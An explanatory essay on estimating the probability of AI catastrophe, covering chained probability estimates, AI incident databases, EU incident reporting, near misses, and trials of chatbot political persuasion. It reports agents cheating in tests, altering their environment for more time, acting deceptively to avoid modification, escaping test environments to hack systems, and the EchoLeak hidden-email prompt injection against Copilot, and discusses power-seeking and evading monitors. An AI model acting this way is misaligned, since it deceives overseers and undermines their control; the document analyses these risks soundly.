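Other people's answers give mixed evidence on whether overall estimates match the product of the estimates for each step. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the report and gave probabilities for the premises that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Some of that difference could come from using medians, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. In a survey of 42 people about a similar list of steps, the overall estimates roughly matched the products, though some respondents may have multiplied their estimates before answering.

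### Estimates that rise and fall together

One analysis checked whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise also tended to give a high probability to another, a possible sign of correlated links. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises, 13 were positive. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of two or fewer negative correlations would have been about 0.4%.

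The author put almost no weight on this result. The correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same few people. To do the calculation, the author also had to drop one reviewer and invent separate numbers for Soares by splitting the ones he gave. The author also wondered whether the post would have included the result if it had been the opposite.

The pattern is plausible. Someone who expects AI abilities to improve in sudden jumps has a reason to think alignment is hard, because methods that work on weaker systems may suddenly stop working. She also has a reason to think people will lose control of AI, because they will have less time to react. But correlations between opinions do not show that the events themselves would happen together.

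Correlations between premises matter most to a reader who is unsure whom to believe. Suppose an optimist gives each of six premises a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 99%. The optimist's overall estimate is one in a million and the pessimist's is 94%. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should average these estimates to get 47%. If she instead averages their answers for each premise and multiplies the averages, she gets 2.6%. That is too low because she has treated the premises as independent, when finding the pessimist right about five of them should make her more confident that he is right about the sixth.

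### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The essay "Dissolving AI Risk" makes the same assumption on a larger scale. It argues that people overestimate the danger because they assign each step a single probability despite being very unsure what that probability is.

Two calculations used the survey mentioned above, in which 42 people from blogs and forums that often discuss AI answered questions about a version of Carlsmith's premises without the 2070 deadline. The first used a single average for each step and gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The second used a distribution for each step, meaning a range of possible values, some more likely than others. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the picks together and did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more.

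Many of the results are low because a high estimate for one step cannot make up for a very low estimate for another. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If one of them falls to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it back to 1.3%. When people's answers to a step range from under 1% to over 90%, six answers picked at random will often include a very low one.

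The mean and median of such results can differ widely. For example, the median of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 60% is 2%, but the mean is 14.5%, because the largest number accounts for most of the total. The mean of the essay's 5,000 results was about 9.6%.

The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, expressed as a probability. Calculating it involved turning each probability into odds, multiplying them together, taking the 5,000th root (in practice, an approximation) and turning the answer back into a probability. Very low results pull this average down much more than they would an ordinary mean.

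A reader objected that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for possible worlds. Suppose a coin toss decides between two bags of marbles, one with 10% red marbles and the other with 0.1%. The chance of drawing a red marble is the ordinary mean, about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, and anyone who took bets on red at those odds would lose money. The author replied that the geometric mean has a good record for combining forecasts from equally good forecasters. That is a fair defence of using it to summarise opinions, but the essay presents the 5,000 results as worlds that people might be living in, and the ordinary mean is correct for that.

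Mixing different people's answers also changes the estimate. Multiplying each person's own answers together gave results with an ordinary mean of 17.3%. Mixing the answers lowered the mean to 9.6%, and then using a different type of average lowered the estimate to 1.6%, though neither change added any information about AI.

The essay is more convincing in its claim that the exact average matters less than the spread. If the danger is probably small but might be very large, finding out which is very valuable. According to the essay's analysis, one of the most useful things to learn is whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take over. This is also where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most.

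### The dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog replied with five ways in which people might escape. Each probability assumes that the earlier ways have failed:

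| Way of escaping | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is not able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is an outrageous risk to take and that the world should do far more to reduce it.

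Max Harms is an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. He accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors that Yudkowsky describes. Bentham's Bulldog had expected this objection and had already answered that his numbers were conditional. Harms accepts that Bentham's Bulldog avoids the most obvious mistakes, but thinks that calling the numbers conditional does not make them conditional.

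Harms's best example is the third row, which assumes that ordinary training has failed to make the AI safe. Yet one of the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives for expecting better methods to succeed is that developers can shape an AI's drives by rewarding good behaviour, which is what ordinary training does. Harms suggests merging this row with the one for ordinary training, giving a single 91% chance of success, which makes it easier to see how optimistic the two estimates are together.

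Whether this matters depends on why ordinary training would fail. If it failed because developers were careless, better methods might still work, but if it failed because nobody could tell what an AI system was aiming for, better methods could easily fail too, and people might also fail to notice near misses. Suppose this second problem lowers the chance that the third way of escaping works from 70% to 40%, and the chance that the fourth works from 60% to 30%. The total chance of catastrophe then rises from 2.6% to 9%.

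The objection that the estimate leaves out routes to catastrophe is weaker. Harms mentions people using an aligned AI for a terrible purpose, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of power to machines. Bentham's Bulldog deliberately left misuse out of the 2.6%, and gave roughly 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or a permanent loss of power in other ways. His list covers the rogue system and the gradual loss of power less well. Harms gives no probabilities, so the routes he mentions show that 2.6% is too low, but not by how much.

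Bentham's Bulldog defends his estimate by noting that someone who found the details too hard and put 50% on every stage would get 3.1%, close to his own answer. But that figure depends only on the number of stages, as Silver's 2% did, so the example is evidence against relying on middling numbers. Harms shows that the same method can just as easily give a high chance of disaster. If a forecaster splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, the chance of disaster comes to 63%.

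The same check applies to Harms's own argument that every part of an alignment plan has to hold, as every part of a bank's security does, because a clever adversary will look for a weak part. Like the pessimists' list of 24 changes, this is a list of things that must all go right, so it matters whether the parts would fail independently and whether anyone could repair one after it failed.

Harms also points out that the book's title is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence. The chance that nobody does is therefore no argument against it, especially since Bentham's Bulldog includes a worldwide ban, which the book recommends, in that 10%. Without the first row, his estimate is 2.9%. He therefore disagrees with the book about nearly everything that would happen after someone built superintelligence, but agrees that the present situation is dangerous.

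### If AI systems do not seek power

Carlsmith expects AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well will usually have an incentive to get more. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Thorstad, who gave premise 3 only a 0.1% chance, wanted a stronger positive argument for it. Another reviewer, Ben Levinstein, said that people are not especially power-seeking, although power would help most of them too.

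The argument has a real gap, because showing that power would be useful to an AI system does not show that the system will try to get it. Its goals may be modest, it may care only about the task in front of it, or the risk of getting caught may be too high. This gap is a reason to doubt the conclusion, but it does not justify being 99.9% sure that the conclusion is false. To defend a probability of 0.1%, Thorstad would need evidence that AI systems will not seek power, or that developers can easily prevent it.

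Even if he is right, AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society and make one another worse, even if no AI system has goals. Eventually a shock that the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

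The accumulative route also has doubtful links. The harms have to reinforce one another faster than people can repair them, and Carlsmith gives reasons to expect repairs. After accidents, companies recall products and governments pass laws, and several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents much smaller than a global disaster. A supporter of the accumulative route needs to show that AI would weaken the institutions that normally make such corrections. Evidence that election fakes or biased hiring models do harm supports only the start of the chain. Carlsmith's 5% covers only power-seeking, so any probability for the accumulative route is additional.

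### Carlsmith's premises at the end of 2026

The first two premises are now nearly settled. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can outperform the best people at one kind of research. AI agents, which plan and act for their users, are also widely available. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent in a month and a half. This answers most of Carlsmith's doubt about whether companies would have reason to build AI that plans. It is weaker evidence about whether these agents understand what power over people would let them do.

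Carlsmith, Wallace and Thorstad disagree mostly about premises other than whether powerful AI will arrive. If evidence raised premises 1 and 2 to 95% each and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's original estimate would go from 5% to 9%. The same evidence would raise Wallace's first number from 10% to 95% and his estimate from about 2% to 16%, while Thorstad's estimate would stay far below one in 100,000.

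For premise 3, there is now plenty of evidence that AI systems misbehave in tests. Harms mentions a research agent from the company Sakana that altered its environment to give itself more time, and a case of Anthropic's model Claude acting deceptively to avoid unwanted changes to itself. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

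These results show that companies release systems with known faults, which supports the part of premise 3 about misaligned systems looking attractive to deploy. They do not show that safe systems are much harder to build. The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra could mean that developers can train most cheating away, or that the model can detect tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises onto more specific claims, includes the claim that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from deployment. Such a system could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Cheating on a task also differs from seeking power, so a reader could reasonably move Carlsmith's 40% a little in either direction.

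The most striking evidence for premise 4 comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. The incidents refute the argument that AI agents would never break out of their developers' control and act against outside systems, so any estimate that was low because of that argument should now be higher.

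Premise 4, however, requires deployed systems to cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, whereas these agents escaped from tests. An agent may also break into a system only to finish a task, not to keep the access afterward. The disclosures show that a small version of the link can happen, but not how often, because nobody outside the companies knows how many test runs ended without an escape.

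These incidents could also be the kind of warning that Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog hope for. The companies noticed them and made them public, and a regulator is preparing to act. But when Bentham's Bulldog gave a 60% chance that people would shut the AI down, he had in mind much larger events, worse than the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. The response to an escape that did limited damage is weak evidence about how people would respond to one that killed thousands.

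Nothing so far has directly tested premise 5, the one on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ. The best available evidence would be a record of how long developers take to notice and stop an escaped agent, and whether that time grows or shrinks as agents become more capable. Premise 6 is a judgement about what makes the future valuable, so no incident or test could settle it.

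## What incident databases can and cannot show

Nobody can count AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability depend on judgement. Many smaller harms have already happened, and three public databases collect reports of incidents, which are events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. A good record of an incident is the most direct evidence that a whole causal chain can occur. People also use the databases to argue that a harm is common, rare or growing, but the records are much weaker evidence for those claims.

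### Three databases and their definitions

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Contributors send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 and that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small number of people happen to read.

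*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to apply a form of the but-for test, although the AI system need not be the main cause of the harm. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies groups of articles about AI, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD counts an event as an incident if AI led to harm "directly or indirectly", and as a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed. In mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

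The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is an independent collection that accepts submissions from the public. According to the definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it covers sudden events that become public and cause "or potentially" cause harm. The definition does not specify how closely the AI must be connected to the harm.

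Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has a stricter standard for classifying AI harms, requiring a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). These differences affect which causal chains count. For example, a forgery that a propagandist could have made equally well with older software might pass the OECD's test but fail the but-for test.

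The databases also overlap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged duplicate records and removed OECD records of events in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC.

Duplicates can distort a trend. The software behind the OECD's incident monitor groups articles about an event for four days and is likely to treat later articles as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

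### Six stages between a harm and a record

Most harms never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages. The harm must be detectable, someone must attribute it to AI, and a record of it must survive. Someone with access to the record must then disclose it, the database must capture the report, and the event must fall within the database's scope.

Suppose that in one year driverless cars injure 1,000 people and hiring models wrongly deny 100,000 applicants an interview. At each stage on the way into an incident database, 90% of the remaining injuries get through, but only 30% of the remaining rejections do, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

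| After this stage | Injuries left | Rejections left |
|---|---|---|
| All real cases | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Detection | 900 | 30,000 |
| Attribution | 810 | 9,000 |
| Recording | 729 | 2,700 |
| Disclosure | 656 | 810 |
| Capture | 590 | 243 |
| Scope | 531 | 73 |

The database would contain about seven injuries for every rejection, even though rejections were 100 times as common. An injury is only three times as likely as a rejection to pass each of the six stages, but this makes it 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to pass all six.

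Trends within one kind of harm are more reliable, because a database that captures a constant share of cases will show the right percentage change. But that share can change. If a scandal made rejected applicants twice as likely to suspect the software, the number of recorded rejections would double without any increase in harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an analysis of the OECD's data, sensibly presents its trends as changes in shares of media coverage.

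In practice, a single stage can lose a larger share of cases than in this example. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of people who had lost money to mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Companies' own monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

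Companies usually know more than anyone else about their own systems' failures, but seldom disclose them. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the investor filings required of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event. The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents. In half of the cases, the company had not mentioned even the general type of risk, either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

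Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm spread across the whole public rarely gives any one person a claim against the company, so it does not become a financial risk.

A company's silence in these filings is weak evidence of either concealment or safety, because the law requires it to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. The comparison also favors companies, because it counts one general sentence about inaccurate chatbots as disclosing the risk behind every later incident of that type. Five companies account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents, and the sample excludes OpenAI because OpenAI does not file these reports. Disclosure habits are also changing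 quickly, as the share of incidents whose type of risk went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

### What one record proves

Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition match follow a short chain:

1. Police run a suspect's photograph through facial-recognition software.
2. The software suggests an innocent person who looks similar.
3. Investigators rely on the match without checking it properly.
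4. Officers arrest that person.

Mengesha and colleagues cite ten cases in eight American states that the American Civil Liberties Union had documented by the end of 2024. A single accurate record proves that all the links in the chain occurred together at least once. Separate studies of the software and of police officers could not prove this, because they might concern different cases. The record also refutes the claim that investigators will always catch a false match.

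An incident record can prove that a causal chain from AI to harm has occurred only if the harm happened and the AI contributed to it. In an older set of classifications on the AI Incident Database's website, coders found that harm had occurred in 41 of 100 incidents and had nearly occurred in 15, and they could not tell in the other 44. Many records also cover only part of the chain that people cite them for. A report of a forged election video, for instance, may prove that someone made and spread it without showing that it changed a vote.

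### Counts without a denominator

To calculate a rate from ten wrongful arrests, a researcher needs a denominator, such as the number of searches police made or the number of arrests that followed a match. State and local police make most of the facial-recognition searches in the United States, and nobody systematically counts their searches. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but dividing ten by that total would be meaningless because different police forces made the arrests. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the problem was getting better or worse.

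The same gap undermines the common argument that AI is very safe because it has billions of users and only a few thousand recorded incidents. The incident count is too low by an unknown factor. Dividing it by the number of users is also wrong for many harms, since a rejected applicant or a wrongly arrested man may never have used the system that harmed him.

The number of incidents can rise while the rate falls, as it did with driverless cars. American companies must report certain crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so crashes nearly doubled but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The mileage is a rough estimate from partial industry figures, and most of the crashes damaged property without injuring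 anyone. Finding out whether the cars made roads safer would also require comparing them with the human drivers they replaced.

The total and the rate can matter for different decisions. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2024 Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm, and that in 2.4 million of them the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. In 2025 the figures were 12 million and 4 million. The rate of bad responses fell from about 60% to 33%, which suggests that the chatbots improved, but the number of bad responses rose by two thirds, which is what matters to someone planning crisis services. These estimates assume that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT apply to every chatbot, and nobody knows how many of the bad responses led to an injury.

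Slow harms are even harder to count. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident as "eventy", because a risk has to produce an event before editors can record it. If a teenager gradually gives up her friends for a chatbot, there may never be an event to report. Passive loss of control may not produce one either. A lack of records is therefore almost no evidence that such harms are rare.

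A harm that has never occurred cannot appear in an incident database. The absence of a catastrophe from these databases shows that the AI systems used so far have not caused one, but it is much weaker evidence about systems with greater abilities or wider permissions.

### Which failure gets the blame

Researchers also use incident records to find out which link in a chain most needs fixing. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They gave each incident one main failure, choosing the one they judged closest to the harm:

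| Main failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed the system | 779 |
| Misuse | 297 |
| The model's behaviour or other technical faults | 196 |
| Handling of private data | 59 |

About a third of the incidents involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, often through AI-made images. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but not enough to protect children, and their worked cases support this. In one, students at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls never used the app, so checks on its users' ages or wellbeing could not have protected them.

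The figure of 196 may leave out incidents in which a technical fault played a part. If a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice and the company never checked her age, both failures may have been necessary for the harm, but only one is counted. Choosing the failure closest to the harm also tends to favour deployment failures and misuse over technical faults, because people usually act after the model has produced its output.

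Even the choice of the failure closest to the harm can be doubtful. In 2025 a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a technical fault and noted the lack of a human check as a contributing failure. But a human check would have come after the software's mistake, and so closer to the handcuffing. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement about failures was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional.

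They also warn that their counts include only reported harms to children, so the counts can't show which harms are most common. Dependence on a chatbot, for example, may be underreported because it develops in private.

### Reconstructing one incident

An investigator needs much more than a news report to find out why each step in a causal chain led to the next. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method based on investigations of human error in fields such as aviation. The investigator looks for system factors, such as flawed training data, and contextual factors, such as a web page containing malicious instructions. She also looks for cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, chooses a bad course of action or carries out a good one badly. The paper uses the term "cognitive errors" without assuming that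 the agent thinks as a person does.

They apply the method to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal the recipient's confidential data without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. Public information shows that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The answer matters because teaching a model to recognise malicious text would not help if it already does.

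An investigator could test these explanations with a log of everything the agent received and did, the model's written reasoning, and the records of changes to the system. Public databases rarely contain any of this, partly because it includes private messages and trade secrets. Companies may also delete it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic kept most inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Even when the written reasoning is available, it can mislead investigators because it does not always match the process that produced the model's answer.

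Fault-tree analysis works backwards from the harm. For a wrongful arrest, a simple tree would be:

wrongful arrest = false match **and** (no independent check **or** an unreliable check)

The investigator looks for evidence about each branch, then divides the branch into more specific causes. If nobody checked the match because the detective thought it was proof, better training might help. If the detective asked a witness who had already seen the matched photograph, the police need a different rule for identifications. Preventing the false match would have prevented this arrest, but requiring a check would not have been enough if the check was unreliable.

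Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Simon Mylius used language models to read incident reports and propose causes for fault trees. A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also uses a language model to list possible causes for each incident in the AI Incident Database. These lists can suggest what to investigate, but a model given only news reports cannot establish a cause the reporters did not know about. Even a complete reconstruction explains only one case. For example, it can show that a missing check contributed to an arrest, but not how often police omit such checks.

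### "Directly or indirectly" in European law

Regulators have to decide how long a causal chain can be before a company no longer has to report the resulting harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

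The word "indirectly" means that a company cannot avoid reporting just because a person acted between the AI's output and the harm. If a high-risk hiring system leads recruiters to discriminate unlawfully, the recruiters' involvement does not by itself remove the duty to report. The definition sets no maximum number of causal links, so difficult cases depend on how strong the connection must be. Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is two days for infrastructure incidents, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

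This standard is sensible for starting an investigation, but a report that meets it is weak proof of causation. The European Commission's draft form, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, asks for the likely cause first and the definite cause in a final report. For the most capable general-purpose models, a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies to describe the "chain of events" behind a serious incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and to analyse the incident's root causes.

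Such reports could fill many of the gaps in the public databases, but they go to authorities, which have no general duty to publish them. The Act's definition also leaves out near misses. California's law on the most advanced models is narrower in most respects, but it covers one kind of event before any harm occurs. Developers must report any model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

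### Near misses and catastrophe

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

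The AI Incident Database accepts near misses only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, editors can record a near miss. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, they usually do not. This rule keeps out routine events, but it also excludes many cases where built-in safeguards worked. Because the database contains mostly failures of these safeguards, researchers cannot use it to estimate how reliable they are.

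Near misses can help to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened:

P(disaster) = P(near miss) × P(last barrier fails given a near miss)

A long run of near misses can be consistent with a substantial risk of disaster. Suppose there have been 200 near misses, and the last barrier held every time. Its chance of failing each time could still be about 1.5%, because even at that rate, 200 successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. If there are 20 near misses a year, that rate means a 26% chance of at least one disaster each year.

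The calculation also assumes that the next near miss will be like the previous 200. For ordinary machinery this may be roughly true. For AI, the barrier might be a person who notices strange behaviour and shuts the system down. That could work 200 times on weak systems and fail on the first system that can hide what it is doing. Companies also learn from near misses, so the barrier may improve. The record cannot show whether that improvement will outweigh the systems' growing ability to hide their behaviour.

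A near miss helps estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe only if the remaining steps in the causal chain are the same for both. A thousand more escapes like those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents would give a better estimate of how often agents escape test environments, but would not test whether people could stop a system that was trying to keep power.

Fewer recorded near misses could mean that systems have become safer, that companies have stopped looking, or that the systems have become better at avoiding detection. To tell these apart, a company could secretly stage failures and measure what share its monitors catch. If that share stayed the same while recorded near misses from real use fell, the company would have better reason to think the danger had fallen too. It would still need to show that the staged failures were as hard to detect as the real ones.

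## Controlled experiments on single links

Incident records can show that a whole chain has happened, but they rarely show how often a single link holds. A randomised trial can measure a single link. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, and then compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, and these chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. If the results differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, the treatment caused the difference.

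The comparison group determines what a trial tests. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for immigration, some watched a short video of a human advocate, and some watched a video unrelated to politics. Comparing the chatbot with the unrelated video tests whether AI can persuade people. The comparison with the advocate matters more for deciding what to blame on AI, because it tests whether AI persuades people better than a campaign could without it.

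A trial usually makes the links before the one it tests hold. Researchers who want to know how a chatbot affects voters pay people to talk to it, so it reaches everyone in the group. Suppose a chain has five links, each with a conditional probability of 0.5, and a trial proves that one of them always holds. Even this perfect result removes only one factor from the product, so the joint probability rises from about 3% to about 6%.

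### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

A campaign could use an AI chatbot to argue with voters one at a time, without forging anything. For this to change an election's result, voters have to talk to the chatbot, change their minds, and stay persuaded until they vote, and there have to be enough of them to overcome the margin. Two large sets of trials, published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025, tested the second step, whether people change their minds.

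Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They ran similar trials with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Afterwards, the Americans who had talked to the Harris chatbot and those who had talked to the Trump chatbot were 2.9 points further apart than their earlier answers would predict. The corresponding figures were 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

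In the American experiment, people moved towards whichever candidate their chatbot supported. The Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who intended to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the Trump chatbot raised the share for Trump by 1.4. News reports gave different impressions of this result. The Star's *Studies* (2025) mentioned only that the chatbots had moved Trump supporters towards Harris, by almost four points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that people moved towards the candidate they liked less.

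Accounts also differ on how far the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters towards Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives 1.5 points, while Czarnek gave 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters*.

The ten-point results compare people whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates. Measured against their own earlier answers, Canadians moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney or 5.2 towards Pierre Poilievre, depending on the chatbot, and Poles moved 5.2 points in either direction. If only one campaign had a chatbot, five points would therefore be a better estimate of its effect than ten.

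A shift on a preference scale also doesn't necessarily change a vote. One of the referees whose reports appear in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) noted that a committed supporter can move from 100 to 98 without a meaningful change in support. But voting intentions changed too. In Canada, the share of participants who intended to vote for Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points after they talked with a chatbot that argued for him. Poilievre's share rose by 7.2 points after participants talked with a chatbot that argued for him and was free to use facts.

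Opinions moved much further on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on it, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. A likely reason is that participants had heard far fewer arguments about psychedelics than Americans had heard about Trump. If so, chatbots may be more dangerous in obscure local votes than in presidential elections.

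*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The average effect on participants' views was 9.4 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters by tailoring arguments to each of them.

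Training mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone arguing that large companies' safeguards will prevent political manipulation therefore has to account for the possibility that a campaign could use a model those companies don't control.

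### Facts, false claims and how long the effect lasts

The chatbots persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

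Much of this information was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive set-up would move people by 15.9 points. In that set-up, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate. The average set-up produced about six claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

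There is little evidence that the false claims made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all their trials, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. Filtering out every false claim would protect voters from misinformation, but might leave most of the persuasive effect intact.

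The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the American effect on candidate preference remained after more than a month, or a quarter if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original view.

The American estimate is less reliable than it seems. Lin and colleagues got it by checking whether the people who changed most immediately after the conversation had also changed most a month later. This is a correlation, so it could have other explanations despite the random assignment. When they compared the two randomly assigned groups, the remaining difference in candidate preference was about a quarter of the original and too small to distinguish from chance. They reasonably argue that the follow-up had too few people to detect such a small effect. The British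 result is therefore better evidence that some persuasion lasts.

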